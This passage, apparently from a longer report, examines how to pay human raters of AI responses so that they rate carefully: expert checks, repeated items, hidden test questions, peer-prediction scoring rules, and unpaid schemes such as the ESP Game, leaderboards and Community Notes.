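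(1 + gη) / 2, where g is the average of 4 × (a − ½) × (e − ½)

If every pair is a close call, g is near zero, and the rater agrees with the expert about half the time no matter how careful she is.

The paper estimates the number of checks needed from four public datasets of comparisons, using scores or reward models to judge how contested each pair is. On three of them, a developer would need 100 to 500 checks per rater to tell a fully careful rater from one who often guesses, even in the best case, where the expert knows exactly how likely careful people are to prefer each response. The fourth dataset, in which most pairs have a clear winner, needs far fewer. For a rater who makes 1,000 comparisons a week, the developer might have to check several hundred of them every week. A company that could afford this could hire the experts to do the rating instead, but it would still need a way to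 check their work.

### Showing the same item twice

The paper's alternative is a self-consistency check, in which the developer repeats some items and counts how often a rater's two answers match. If a careful rater contradicts herself with probability δ/2, the two answers match with probability [1 + (1 − δ)η] / 2, which no longer depends on other people's opinions.

The advantage is largest when opinions are divided. The following table assumes that 70% of careful people, experts included, prefer the same response in every pair. The last column gives roughly how many checks it takes to tell the two raters apart with a 10% risk of error in each direction:

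| What the developer counts | Rater careful on every item | Rater who guesses on 20% of items | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches with an expert | 58% | 56.4% | 6,300 |
| Matches with herself, if care gives 99% | 99% | 89.2% | 35 |
| Matches with herself, if care gives 90.5% | 90.5% | 82.4% | 120 |

Real datasets mix close calls with easier pairs, so they need fewer expert checks than the first row suggests.

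The 99% in the second row is the value *How Humans Help LLMs* assumes in its main pay calculations. The paper simulated its raters, and measured self-agreement among real raters is usually lower. The 90.5% comes from *Soft Measures for Extracting Causal Collective Intelligence* (2024), where raters chose between two sets of causal claims extracted from a text. In *Developing Consistency Among Undergraduate Graders Scoring Open-Ended Statistics Tasks* (2024), five graders marked the same student answers twice, about ten weeks apart. Their self-agreement ranged from 0.57 to 0.82 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the course instructor was the most consistent.

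Subjective judgments can be even less stable. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators re-rated how subjective 250 texts were, including texts on which they had first disagreed widely. Their new scores correlated with their own earlier ones at only 0.58 and 0.42, but with each other's new scores at 0.68. The ratings in *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) fit the theory better, correlating at 0.79 within the same person and about 0.67 between different people. All these figures mix honest changes of mind with inattention, so a careful rater's true consistency remains unknown. A developer would have to measure it on its own task before setting a pass mark.

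Repeats also need some disguise. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), a study in which people judged how similar pairs of AI responses were, showed pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order. In a comparison task, reversing the order would also expose a rater who always clicks the first response, because her preferred answer would change every time. The study also included pairs of identical responses to check attention.

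But repeated questions still don't catch a rater who always picks the longer response, and the coin-flip model doesn't account for her. If a bonus requires 18 matches out of 20, a careful rater with 90.5% self-agreement earns it only 71% of the time. The rater using the shortcut earns it every time with less effort, so raising the bonus only makes the shortcut more attractive. Self-consistency is therefore a sensible way to look for random clicking, but a risky basis for pay unless the developer has another way to catch shortcuts.

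### Why extra tests help less than expected

If the pass mark is 80%, a rater who is right 90% of the time has a 7% chance of failing with ten test questions and a less than 0.1% chance with 100. Classical statistics predicts this exponential fall by assuming that her accuracy is fixed. But a rater who is almost certain to pass can put in less effort, which would lower her accuracy.

To see how much she relaxes, let her choose any accuracy between 60% and 90%, with each percentage point costing her the same amount of effort and the full climb still costing $4. The bonus is $6 and the pass mark stays at 80%:

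| Hidden tests | Accuracy that suits her best | Chance of missing the bonus | Chance if she stayed at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 87% | 12% | 7% |
| 100 | 86% | 3% | Under 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 1% | Practically zero |

More test questions measure the rater's accuracy more precisely, so she can aim closer to the pass mark. The developer can raise the mark to keep her at 90%, but she will still leave only a small margin and sometimes fall short of the mark.

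*How Humans Help LLMs* analyzes this effect for checks with a yes-or-no result. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to many other measures, such as quality scores for written answers. It compares the developer's position with an ideal one in which the developer could see effort directly. The two differ mainly because a risk-averse rater wants compensation for the risk of missing the bonus.

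Their derivation is easiest to follow when each test gives a score that varies around the rater's true quality with a standard deviation of 1. If she aims a distance d above the pass mark, a little more quality raises her expected bonus at the rate

b × √(n / 2π) × exp(−n × d² / 2)

This is a bell curve centered on the pass mark, and it gets taller and narrower as n grows. She keeps improving until the gain no longer outweighs the extra effort, which happens roughly √(log n / n) above the mark. There, her chance of missing the bonus is of order 1/√(n log n), and so is the developer's shortfall from the ideal. Going from 100 tests to 400 therefore divides the shortfall by only about 2.3.

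Paying a set amount for each correct test works better in theory. The shortfall is then proportional to 1/n, so quadrupling n cuts it to a quarter, and *How Humans Help LLMs* proves that no contract can achieve a faster rate. In the ten-test example, $1.35 per correct answer would be enough, because a careful rater gets three more right on average. With no pass mark, the reward for one more correct answer stays the same, which was also Holmström's argument for steady commissions. But even a careless rater would get six tests right and collect $8.10, so the developer would have to lower base pay. Liu and colleagues add that a bonus with a pass mark gives the developer clearer control over the quality raters choose.

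These rates describe how fast the shortfall shrinks, but not how large it is in dollars for a given project. Calculating that would require knowing how much raters dislike effort and risk, which developers rarely know.

### An experiment with ordinary-looking tests

Liu and colleagues conclude from the theory that a test needs a certain answer, because otherwise a reply marked wrong may be an honest difference of opinion. The test also needs to look like the other items, so that raters treat both alike. The researchers suggest using a few dozen to a hundred tests, chosen from the pairs on which a reward model is most confident of the winner. Experts can then remove any bad ones. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model agreed with the recorded preference on more than 90% of the tenth of pairs where it was most confident.

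They tried the method on Prolific, where 90 people chose the safer of two AI responses in each of nine pairs. Two of the pairs were tests, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. Half the participants saw ordinary pairs as tests. The other half saw the same two pairs with an added sentence telling them which response to select, which is a common kind of attention check in surveys. The table shows people's accuracy on the other seven pairs:

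| Kind of test | Got both tests right | Missed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pair | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Attention check | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The researchers conclude that ordinary-looking tests are better at identifying good raters. That is plausible, since an attention check mainly measures whether someone noticed an instruction. Here the check could even penalize careful people, because its instruction was sometimes to select the less safe response. But the evidence is weak. With 45 people per group and seven pairs each, chance alone could easily produce a four-point difference between the two gaps, even if half of each group had passed.

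The experiment also compared people who passed with people who failed, which shows how well a test sorts raters. Liu and colleagues suggest that the ordinary tests may also have influenced behavior more, but everyone was offered the same bonus and nobody worked without tests. Finding out whether hidden tests make feedback raters more careful would require a comparison with a group that has none, over far more than nine items.

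### When the right answer is in dispute

The two rules can conflict. If most items are close calls and every test has an obvious answer, raters can spot the tests. A rater comparing two condolence letters can read just far enough to see that both are decent, conclude that this isn't a test, and pick either one. Clear-cut tests therefore encourage care mainly on clear-cut items. To encourage care on close calls, a developer needs a way to pay raters that doesn't depend on a known answer.

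Including contested items would make the tests harder to spot, but it would penalize raters who disagree with the answer key. A careful rater from a different culture than the people who wrote the key might honestly agree with it 75% of the time. She would then pass at least eight of ten tests only 53% of the time. With the $5.25 bonus, being careful would raise her expected pay by $1.88, less than the $4 it costs her. Although the bonus makes care worthwhile for a typical rater, she would do better to be careless unless she learned to predict the key, and either way the training signal would lose her opinion.

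Tests can also miss raters who are consistently wrong. The risk is especially high when a reward model chooses the questions, because it may have learned earlier raters' shortcuts and be most confident where the longer response is also better. If picking the longer response gives the right answer on 85% of the test questions, a rater who does nothing else passes 82% of the time. The bonus would have to exceed $36 to make careful reading worthwhile for her, even if the shortcut did no better than chance on ordinary items.

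Some simple tests check even less. *Crowdsourcing for Usability Testing* (2012) considered asking people evaluating a website to report the first word on it. A correct answer would show that they had opened the site, but not that they had tried to use it properly. A test of AI feedback should require the skill the developer is paying for. For factual answers, the test could include pairs in which a specialist has confirmed that the longer, more confident response contains an error and the shorter one doesn't. These could be mixed with pairs in which the longer response is right.

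## How can honest ratings be rewarded when no correct answer is known?

On close calls, hidden test questions do little to encourage care, and a developer has little to compare a rater's answers with except other raters' answers. The simplest approach is to pay a rater whenever her answer matches that of a randomly chosen colleague. This approach has a serious flaw, and much of the research on peer prediction, the family of payment rules behind the earlier test for AI copying, tries to fix it.

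### Why paying for agreement fails

Suppose two raters compare the same pairs of responses and are paid for agreeing. The first response is better in half the pairs, and each rater picks the better one 80% of the time. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. If both always click the first response, they agree every time and earn the maximum without reading the responses, and neither can earn more by starting to read.

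Economists call this an equilibrium, a situation in which nobody gains by changing only their own behavior. Honest rating is also an equilibrium. If a rater's colleague is honest, the two agree 68% of the time when she is honest too and 50% of the time when she always clicks the first response. But both raters earn less by rating honestly than they would if both always clicked the first response, and honest rating takes more work.

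When raters are paid for agreeing with each other and one rating is much more common than the other, honesty may not be an equilibrium. Suppose raters mark single answers as acceptable or unacceptable, 90% of the answers are acceptable, and raters are right 80% of the time. When a rater thinks an answer is unacceptable, there is only a 31% chance that she is right, because bad answers are rare and she sometimes makes mistakes. The chance that an honest colleague also says "unacceptable" is 38%. She therefore earns more by saying "acceptable", which discourages her from giving the warnings a developer most needs.

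### Paying for surprisingly common answers

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed rewarding answers that are more common than people predicted. Each rater gives her own answer and estimates what percentage of the others will give each answer. Her own answer then earns

ln(actual share giving that answer / average predicted share)

The average is a geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n predictions. Suppose 40% of raters prefer the plainer of two condolence letters. They expect 35% of people to agree with them, while raters who prefer the warmer letter expect only 19% to choose the plainer one. The average prediction for the plainer letter is 24.3%, so choosing it scores ln(40/24.3) = 0.50, even though it is the minority answer. Choosing the warmer letter scores −0.21 because it was less popular than predicted.

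Honesty is rewarded because a rater's own reaction is evidence about other people's. If she prefers the plainer letter, she has reason to think that people who don't share this preference underestimate how common it is. From her point of view, others are more likely to underestimate her own answer than any other. Prelec proved that truthful answers maximize the expected score even for people who believe they are in the minority. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions of other people's answers.

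The method suits a one-time survey better than a rating project. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) points out that the method's guarantee depends on a very large number of people answering each question. A developer can rarely afford more than a few ratings per item. A later version works with small groups, but raters can again earn the maximum by all giving the same answer.

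Predicting percentages also adds work to every item. In Prelec's zero-sum version, where one rater's gain is another's loss, raters as a group earn the same total however carefully they work. MIT's *Bayesian truth serum* reports that researchers there have applied the method to artistic judgments, chess, medical diagnoses and forecasting. It was also one of the two schemes that raised accuracy in Shaw, Horton and Chen's experiment.

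### Subtracting the agreement that habits produce

Dasgupta and Ghosh's own rule needs no predictions. Like the test for AI copying, it subtracts the agreement that comes from habit or chance, but it doesn't group the items by an AI model's answers first:

score = agreement on the same item − agreement across different items

In the example with two equally likely answers, honest raters who are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of shared items. Across different items they agree 50% of the time, so they score 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. Raters who always click the first response agree 100% of the time in both cases and score 1 − 1 = 0. Raters who toss a coin score 0.50 − 0.50 = 0.

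To turn the score into pay, the developer chooses a sum of money per point. When the two answers are equally likely, a rater who is right with probability p, matched with a colleague who is right with probability q, can expect

(2p − 1) × (2q − 1) / 2

The reward for care therefore depends on how careful the other raters are. Suppose careful reading takes effort that a rater values at 2 cents per item and raises her accuracy from 50% to 80%. If the other raters are right 80% of the time, care earns her 0.18 more points per item on average, so a point must be worth at least 11 cents to make up for the effort. If they are right only 60% of the time, care earns her 0.06 more points, and a point must be worth at least 33 cents.

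Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that full effort with honest reporting is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays raters more. They also proved that it becomes essentially the only equilibrium if there is any chance that one of an item's raters will be honest and more accurate than a coin toss, whatever the others do. The developer doesn't need to know which rater this is.

Both results assume that a rater who makes no effort can only guess at random. This assumption fits poorly for comparing two chatbot answers, because a rater can see at a glance which one is longer and could choose on that basis.

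### Everyone picks the longer response

Suppose that length has nothing to do with quality and that the longer response appears first in half the pairs. Raters who all pick the longer one agree on every shared item but on only half of the mismatched ones. They score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, nearly three times the honest raters' score. Even raters who never made a mistake would score no higher than 0.5.

Raters don't need to conspire for this to happen. If a share x of the pool always picks the longer answer and everyone else is honest, an honest rater can expect 0.18 × (1 − x) points per item, and a rater who goes by length can expect 0.5 × x. Going by length earns more points once x passes about 26%, even before counting the effort it saves. At that point the training signal would still favor better answers, which would win 59% of comparisons even when they were shorter, but the rater score would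 already be encouraging more raters to stop reading.

A developer can adapt the test for AI copying to guard against other shortcuts it knows about. If it groups the pairs by which response is longer, instead of by a chatbot's answers, raters who choose by length score zero and honest raters still score 0.18. But this works only for shortcuts the developer has thought of and can measure.

### Why some expert checks are needed

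Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) proved in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that no payment rule based only on raters' reports can rule out every shortcut. Their proof covers rules that work for any group of three or more people without advance knowledge of how opinions are distributed, which includes nearly all practical rules.

Careful reading produces one pattern of reports, and a shortcut such as judging by length produces another. If the shortcut's pattern pays at least as well, raters have no reason to read. If careful reading pays better, there could be another set of items on which the two patterns are swapped. The shortcut would then pay better, because payments depend only on the reports and not on how raters arrived at them. If reading and the shortcut produce the same pattern, the shortcut is more attractive because it takes less effort.

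Gao and colleagues propose having a trusted expert judge a random share of the items. On those items, a rater's pay depends on how well she agrees with the expert. For the rest, the researchers found that paying a flat amount works better than peer prediction.

An example shows why. Suppose care costs 2 cents per item, careful raters are right 80% of the time, and the expert is right 90% of the time. On checked items, the developer pays $1 per point on Dasgupta and Ghosh's score, with the expert as the colleague. A careful rater then averages 0.24 points and one who follows length averages zero. With flat pay on the other items, care is worthwhile once the expert checks about 8% of them. If the developer uses peer prediction on the other items, raters who all follow length earn more on those than honest raters do, and the expert checks have to outweigh that advantage:

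| Pay on unchecked items | Share the expert must check |
|---|---|
| Flat amount | 8% |
| Peer prediction at 10 cents per point | 19% |
| Peer prediction at $1 per point | 61% |

At these levels, careful work pays each rater at least as much as she would earn if everyone rated by length. Another advantage of flat pay is that a rater's best choice no longer depends on what her colleagues do. Gao and colleagues report that a similar system worked well for peer grading over three years of a large class, although they designed that system themselves.

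One reply to this argument is that it sets a very high standard, because it requires honesty to pay better than any shortcut the whole pool might adopt. If most raters are already honest and the developer only wants to stop individuals from slacking, peer prediction may need no expert checks. This reply is reasonable for a new pool, but less so for one in which a quarter of raters already rate by length.

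Cost is another objection. Gao and colleagues count only the expert's checks and treat the rewards as free, which is true of grades or points on a website but not of pay. Dasgupta and Ghosh argued in 2013 that randomly checking enough items to motivate crowd workers would waste too much effort. If 8% of items are checked, about eight pairs determine the pay of a rater who judges 100, so luck matters a great deal. The expert must also judge quality well, which is doubtful on matters of taste.

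Gao and colleagues also describe a compromise by Luca de Alfaro and colleagues, which arranges people in layers. Experts check the top layer, and each lower layer is scored against the one above it. In theory, people in every layer will then rate honestly if the top layer has a strong enough incentive and everyone knows which layer they are in. A rating project could use a few senior raters as the top layer, which would take far fewer expert hours than checking everyone. But if the senior raters and the experts share a bias, the whole pool will learn it.

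### Using a third response to score a comparison

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule treats items as interchangeable, but comparisons of AI responses are often connected. If response A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is probably better than C. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) bases a payment rule on this connection.

Suppose a rater says that A is better than B. The developer chooses a third response, C, and checks how one colleague compared C with A and how another compared C with B. If A is better than B, C should beat B more often than it beats A. The rater therefore earns 2 points if C beat B and lost to A, loses 2 points if C beat A and lost to B, and otherwise gets nothing. If every rater is right 80% of the time on every pair, honest raters average 0.24 points, while raters who always give the same answer average zero.

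Chen and colleagues proved that honesty is an equilibrium, and that no equilibrium in which everyone follows the same strategy pays more. They assume that raters have similar tastes and that majorities are consistent, so that if most people prefer A to B and B to C, an even larger majority prefers A to C. In their example of differing tastes, some people want a phone with the newest technology and others want a cheap, reliable one. Someone from the first group whose pay depends on two people from the second may earn more by misreporting her preference. The same could happen when raters from different cultures judge a condolence letter.

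The rule can't detect a shared preference for length, because ranking responses by length is also perfectly consistent. By the same calculation, raters who all pick the longer response average 0.67 points. The proof rules this out by assuming that a rater learns nothing about a pair except her honest judgment of it.

A developer would also need at least three responses to every request. If its existing comparisons don't link up in the right way, it may have to add more comparisons. Chen and colleagues' general method for adding them requires at most six times as many comparisons.

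A test of the payment rule used a survey in which people had ranked ten kinds of sushi. It covered 249 women of similar age who had grown up mostly in the same part of Japan and had taken more than five minutes over their rankings, because such a group was likely to fit the rule's assumptions. More than 75% would have earned a positive amount, compared with about 50% if everyone had answered at random. Up to a quarter of these apparently honest people would therefore have earned nothing or lost money. They weren't working under the payment rule, so the test doesn't show whether it would have made them more careful.

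### Scores that decide a bonus or a job

All the rules so far give honest raters the highest score on average. But employers often pay a bonus only to raters who score above a pass mark, or dismiss those who score below one. A rater then cares about her chance of passing, and dishonest ratings can sometimes improve that chance even though they lower her average score.

*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a rule much like Dasgupta and Ghosh's, applied to two questions. Scores range from −1 to 1, and a rater gets −1 only if she gives different answers to the two questions and her colleague disagrees with both. If each rater is right 80% of the time and the two possible answers are equally likely, an honest rater gets −1 about 5% of the time, while one who gives the same answer to both questions never does. If raters lose their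 jobs for scoring −1, giving the same answer twice is the safe choice, even though its average score is lower.

The researchers therefore looked for rules with a stronger guarantee, called stochastic dominance. Under such a rule, if a rater's colleagues are honest, being honest gives her at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as any other strategy would. She then has no reason to be dishonest, however the employer turns scores into pay, as long as a higher score never lowers her pay.

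One way to get this guarantee is to hold a lottery in which a rater's score sets their chance of winning a fixed prize. On a scale from −1 to 1, an honest rater who averages 0.18 has a 59% chance of winning, compared with 50% for a rater who always gives the same answer. Raters can do better only by raising that chance. But a single lottery makes pay depend mostly on luck, so the researchers suggest dividing the questions into groups and holding a lottery for each.

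Their other solution, called enforced agreement, keeps pay closer to the quality of the work. The developer decides in advance how many times each answer should appear, such as 50 "first" and 50 "second" in 100 comparisons. If a rater answers "first" 53 times, the software changes three of those answers at random, then pays her for simple agreement with a colleague. A rater who answers "first" every time has half her answers changed and gains nothing from the habit. The developer should change only the copy used to score raters and keep the original answers for training.

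Enforced agreement has the stronger guarantee only when there are two possible answers and one rater seeing an answer makes it more likely that her colleague saw it too. Zhang and colleagues tested it in simulations based on two real datasets, one on whether chemical compounds were suitable for synthesis and the other on the mood of 300 tweets. With two possible answers, pay usually depended more on effort, relative to luck, under enforced agreement than under other rules with the same guarantee. In a simulated project with 50 workers and 500 tasks, enforced agreement was also the cheapest way to motivate a given amount of effort. The simulated workers responded perfectly to incentives, but real workers may not.

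The paper also shows that rewarding simple agreement has the stronger guarantee if the answer that seems right to a rater is always the one that most likely seemed right to her colleague. Comparisons in random order often meet this condition, because "first" and "second" are equally likely to be right. A developer might then not need a complicated formula to keep a rater honest when her colleagues are honest. The condition fails when a rater knows that her taste is unusual. If she prefers the plainer letter but knows that most people like warmth, she will agree with a colleague more often by choosing the warmer one.

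### Paying for agreement between rankings

*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) extends simple agreement to raters who rank several responses. Each rater earns a point for every pair of responses she ranks in the same order as another rater, and loses a point for every pair they rank differently. Four responses make six pairs, so two raters who agree on five and disagree on one each get 5 − 1 = 4 points.

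This simple rule provably has the stronger guarantee if nothing distinguishes the responses in advance and each rater is more likely to put any two in the right order than the wrong one. Raters need not be equally accurate. The proof starts with a dishonest ranking and corrects it one neighboring pair at a time. Each correction leaves the rater with at least as good a chance of reaching any given score, so the honest ranking at the end is at least as good as any other. The guarantee also covers simpler reports, such as choosing the best three responses or sorting them into good, borderline and bad.

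It applies to one rater's choice when everyone else is honest. A whole pool could still earn the maximum score by always ranking responses in the order they appear on the screen. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues suggest shuffling and rephrasing the responses separately for each rater. Most developers could easily shuffle them. Rephrasing is riskier because a developer that wants to know which wording people prefer can't change the wording before raters see it.

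Neither measure stops raters from following a cue they can all still see. Chen and colleagues give the example of people who rank reviews of research papers by the prestige of the authors' institutions, and they expect their rule to work less well in such cases.

In simulations with 25 raters and 30 items, honest rankings were more likely than random ones to reach any given score, as the theory predicts. When the researchers applied the rule to the sushi survey, participants' real rankings usually earned more than random ones, but there were some scores they were no more likely to reach. Average pay fell as the researchers scrambled a person's ranking more, which suggests that partly careless work would also earn less.

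The following table applies these rules to the same imaginary pool. Honest raters are right 80% of the time on every pair, and length has nothing to do with quality. The rules use different scales, so the figures are comparable only within a row:

| Payment rule | Honest raters | Everyone always picks the first | Everyone picks the longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement, same order for all | 0.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
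| Agreement minus habit | 0.18 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Comparison with a third response | 0.24 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Enforced agreement, 100 items | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Ranking agreement per pair, shuffled | 0.36 | 0 | 1.00 |

Every rule after the first makes blind clicking pay less than honesty. None does the same for following length.

### What people did under such rules

These proofs describe what a rater who wants as much money as possible should do, which may not be what people actually do. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reports the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction. Workers on Mechanical Turk played a repeated game in groups, in real time, with pay that depended on one another's reports. The researchers used a statistical model to infer each player's strategy from their choices, and found that players learned to coordinate on answers that revealed nothing about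 what they had seen.

The experiment used a repeated game with quick results, which makes coordination easier than it would be for raters who work alone on different items. But raters on a long project have months to notice which habits go with a good score, and some share tips in group chats. They could also come to coordinate over time, especially if a developer reports scores often.

Other results are more encouraging. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown cite three studies in which people reported truthfully under rules of this kind: Shaw and colleagues' experiment, a 2012 survey by Leslie John and colleagues about questionable research practices, and a 2014 study by Boi Faltings and colleagues on countering bias in crowd work. The results may differ partly because people who answer a survey once have little opportunity to discover a profitable pattern.

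Researchers have proposed more than 25 rules for rewarding truthful answers, but the evidence that they work on real people is limited and mostly weak. Many of the rules are also hard to explain. Few raters could check that honesty maximizes the logarithm of a ratio, so most have to trust the employer's assurance that it does. If they behave more honestly, they may be responding to that assurance and not to the formula. Raters who already distrust their scores may not believe the employer. Ranking agreement has the advantage that a developer can explain it in a sentence.

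Simulations on real data can show what each kind of behavior would earn, but not which kind people would choose if their pay depended on it. Shnayder and Parkes, in *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, applied several rules to three million assessments that students on the online course platform edX had made of one another's work. Their simulations included cases in which participants coordinated on cues that carried little information.

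The recent papers all mention AI feedback as a possible use, but none reports that an AI developer has adopted such a rule or tested it on paid feedback raters. They also assume that raters care only about their score, so their guarantees don't cover a rater who would give up some pay to influence what the model learns.

A developer that wanted to try peer prediction could first calculate the scores without basing pay on them. Experts could then review a sample of work by high and low scorers, including pairs in which the longer response was worse. If the high scorers did no better than the low scorers on those pairs, basing pay on the scores would probably teach the other raters to favor longer responses too.

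## What changes when raters work for fun, status or influence?

Payment rules work only on raters who want the money. Many useful judgments have come from unpaid raters who were enjoying a game, competing with colleagues or trying to change what other people read. The threat of docked pay can't deter these raters, but they can still gain from a careless or dishonest answer.

### A game that produced 50 million labels

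In August 2003, von Ahn and Dabbish of Carnegie Mellon University launched the ESP Game, an online game whose players labeled images without being asked to. *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (2004) describes how the server paired strangers at random and showed both the same picture. They couldn't communicate, and each typed words until one matched a word the other had typed. They then scored points and moved to the next picture. Each pair had two and a half minutes for 15 pictures and earned a large bonus for finishing the set. Players were told only to guess what their partner was typing, but the picture was all they had in common, so the matching word usually described it.

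In four months, 13,630 people playing the ESP Game produced nearly 1.3 million labels for about 294,000 images. More than 80% of them came back on another day. Pairs produced 3.89 labels a minute on average, which implies that a typical player spent no more than about 48 minutes on the game in total. But 33 people, about a quarter of 1% of players, played over 1,000 games each, which implies that they did roughly an eighth of the playing or more. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game* (Jain and Parkes, 2013) reports that by July 2008 at least 200,000 people had played and the game had collected over 50 million labels. Google licensed the game in 2006 and ran its own version until September 2011, according to EduTechWiki's *ESP game* (2013).

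The labels were mostly accurate. In one test, 15 people looked at 20 images, each shown with its first six labels. They said they would use about 85% of the labels to describe the picture to someone who couldn't see it, and that under 2% were unrelated to the picture. But the researchers drew these images from just 1,023 that already had more than five labels, so the test covered only pictures on which many pairs had agreed.

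Most of these people probably would not have labeled pictures just for the sake of it. The game gave them an intrinsic motivation to do so, but it also gave them a separate goal of matching their partner as fast as possible.

### Why players settled on easy words

The ESP Game rewarded agreement with points instead of money, so its players had the same reason as Feyisetan's paired workers to type "dog" for a beagle. Jain and Parkes modeled a player who chooses between low effort, which brings only common words to mind, and high effort, which also brings rarer ones. They proved that if players want to match quickly and every match scores the same, low effort is the better choice whether or not the partner tries hard.

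A simplified version shows why. Suppose each player types one word for a picture of a beagle. A player who only glances at it types "dog". One who looks closely types "dog" 60% of the time and "beagle" 40% of the time. The table gives her chance of a match:

| | Partner glances | Partner looks closely |
|---|---|---|
| She glances | 100% | 60% |
| She looks closely | 60% | 52% |

One player of Google's version wrote in a comment on Cutts's blog post *Google Image Labeler Game* that "man" and "woman" matched easily. The player disliked using these labels but was tempted by the higher score.

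The game's designers had expected players to start with general words, so they made each agreed label a taboo word the next time the picture appeared. Later pairs then had to agree on a different label. The game showed up to six taboo words per picture and also blocked the singular and plural forms of those words, and any phrase containing them.

Taboo words stopped players from repeating a label, but the next label was often predictable too. *Rethinking the ESP Game* (Weber, Robertson and Vojnovic, 2007) describes a program that played without seeing the picture and chose words from patterns in existing labels. It matched its human partner on 69% of all images, and on 81% of those with at least one taboo word. Players who couldn't type "man" often typed "guy". Among the images labeled "guy", 81% also had the label "man", according to Jain and Parkes' summary of the research. A rater who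 ignored the item could therefore have earned a good score while giving the developer little information it couldn't have guessed.

Google tried giving more points for more descriptive words, but Weber and colleagues thought the difference was too small. They suggested scoring each label by how unlikely it was, given the labels the image already had. In the beagle example, suppose a match on "beagle" earns double points. Against a partner who looks closely, looking closely is worth 0.36 + 2 × 0.16 = 0.68 points and glancing is worth 0.60. Jain and Parkes proved that high effort can be an equilibrium under such scoring, for instance when each word earns a fixed number of points more than the next most common one. But in the example, glancing is still better against a partner who glances, so players who already use easy words might not change.

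Rewarding rare words can also attract a different kind of gaming, in which players agree on a list of words to type whatever the picture shows. If enough players use the same list, they can match without looking. Another comment on Cutts's post complained that partners were typing words like "carcinoma" and "bequeathing" for unrelated pictures. Von Ahn and Dabbish had planned for this by pairing people at random and refusing to pair players who shared an internet address. They expected to detect a scheme by a sharp drop in the time pairs took to agree, and they kept recordings of earlier games to use as partners if one spread.

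A rating project could borrow the taboo rule for rubrics and written criticism. If three raters had already complained about an answer's length, a fourth would have to find another fault. This would make the criticism more varied, but raters might start inventing faults once they ran out of real ones. The ESP Game handled a similar problem by retiring a picture when pairs kept passing on it. The rule wouldn't work for plain comparisons, which have only two possible answers. A game also needs quick items, and ten seconds is enough to label a picture but not to compare two pages of legal advice.

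### Leaderboards and prizes

Status can motivate people to do a lot of work quickly. In 2023 Databricks, a US data company, needed examples to train a chatbot model called Dolly and didn't want to use ChatGPT's output. Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023) describes a "gamified" drive in which employees wrote examples and edited one another's. Databricks' chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, said the drive produced 15,000 pairs of prompts and responses from a workforce of close to 5,000 people in 40 countries. According to Databricks' announcement of the data, the company updated a leaderboard every night and promised a prize to the top 20 contributors. The drive passed 15,000 examples within a week, and Databricks then ended it because it feared losing too much of its employees' working time.

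Fifteen thousand examples is only about three per employee, and the published file doesn't show who wrote each one, so outsiders can't tell whether a few dozen competitors wrote most of them. Databricks later fixed entries with duplicated responses and removed footnote marks left over from Wikipedia. People in a hurry make both kinds of mistake, but neither proves that anyone was gaming the contest, since employees could copy Wikipedia passages as source material for some tasks.

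OpenAssistant, a volunteer project from the same year, was much larger. Its organizers reported that more than 13,500 volunteers wrote about 161,000 messages in 35 languages and gave about 461,000 quality ratings, or about 34 ratings each on average. The project used a leaderboard to encourage them. The organizers warned that contributions were very uneven and that the data overrepresented the values and interests of the most active people. Of the 226 contributors who answered a survey, 89% were men, and the median age was 26.

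Uneven participation can distort the training signal even if everyone is honest. Suppose 980 volunteers each make 10 comparisons, while 20 people competing for the top of the leaderboard each make 1,000. The 20 supply 67% of the data. If 60% of the ordinary volunteers' choices favor concise answers but only 25% of the leaders' choices do, concise answers win 36.5% of comparisons. A reward model trained on this data would score longer answers higher, even though ordinary volunteers usually chose concise ones. If the developer used at most 50 comparisons from each person, concise answers would win 56.8%.

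A cap of this kind discards most of the work the leaderboard produced. Stopping points at the same limit would be better, so that nobody does work the developer won't use. The forecasting tournament avoided the problem because its leaderboards ranked accuracy, but a project without correct answers is more likely to count contributions. Prizes for the top 20 also do little to motivate someone in 400th place. That may not matter in a one-week contest, but it would in a project that needs people for a year.

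### Community Notes: influence that depends on opponents

On the social network X, volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate whether the notes are helpful. X pays neither group, but both can influence what millions of people read, because a note with good enough ratings appears under the post for everyone.

New volunteers can only rate notes. They earn the right to write them when enough of their early ratings match the status a note eventually receives. This rater score has the usual weakness of rewarding people for predicting a verdict, so someone in a hurry to start writing could rate only the notes whose final status looks obvious.

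If X simply counted votes, whichever political side had more active volunteers would decide what appeared. Its published algorithm looks for notes that people with opposed views both find helpful. It explains each rating with a formula:

rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The software infers viewpoints by looking at which raters tend to agree, without labels for who is on the left or the right. It then estimates the other terms to fit the ratings as closely as possible. A note normally appears once its helpfulness reaches about 0.4.

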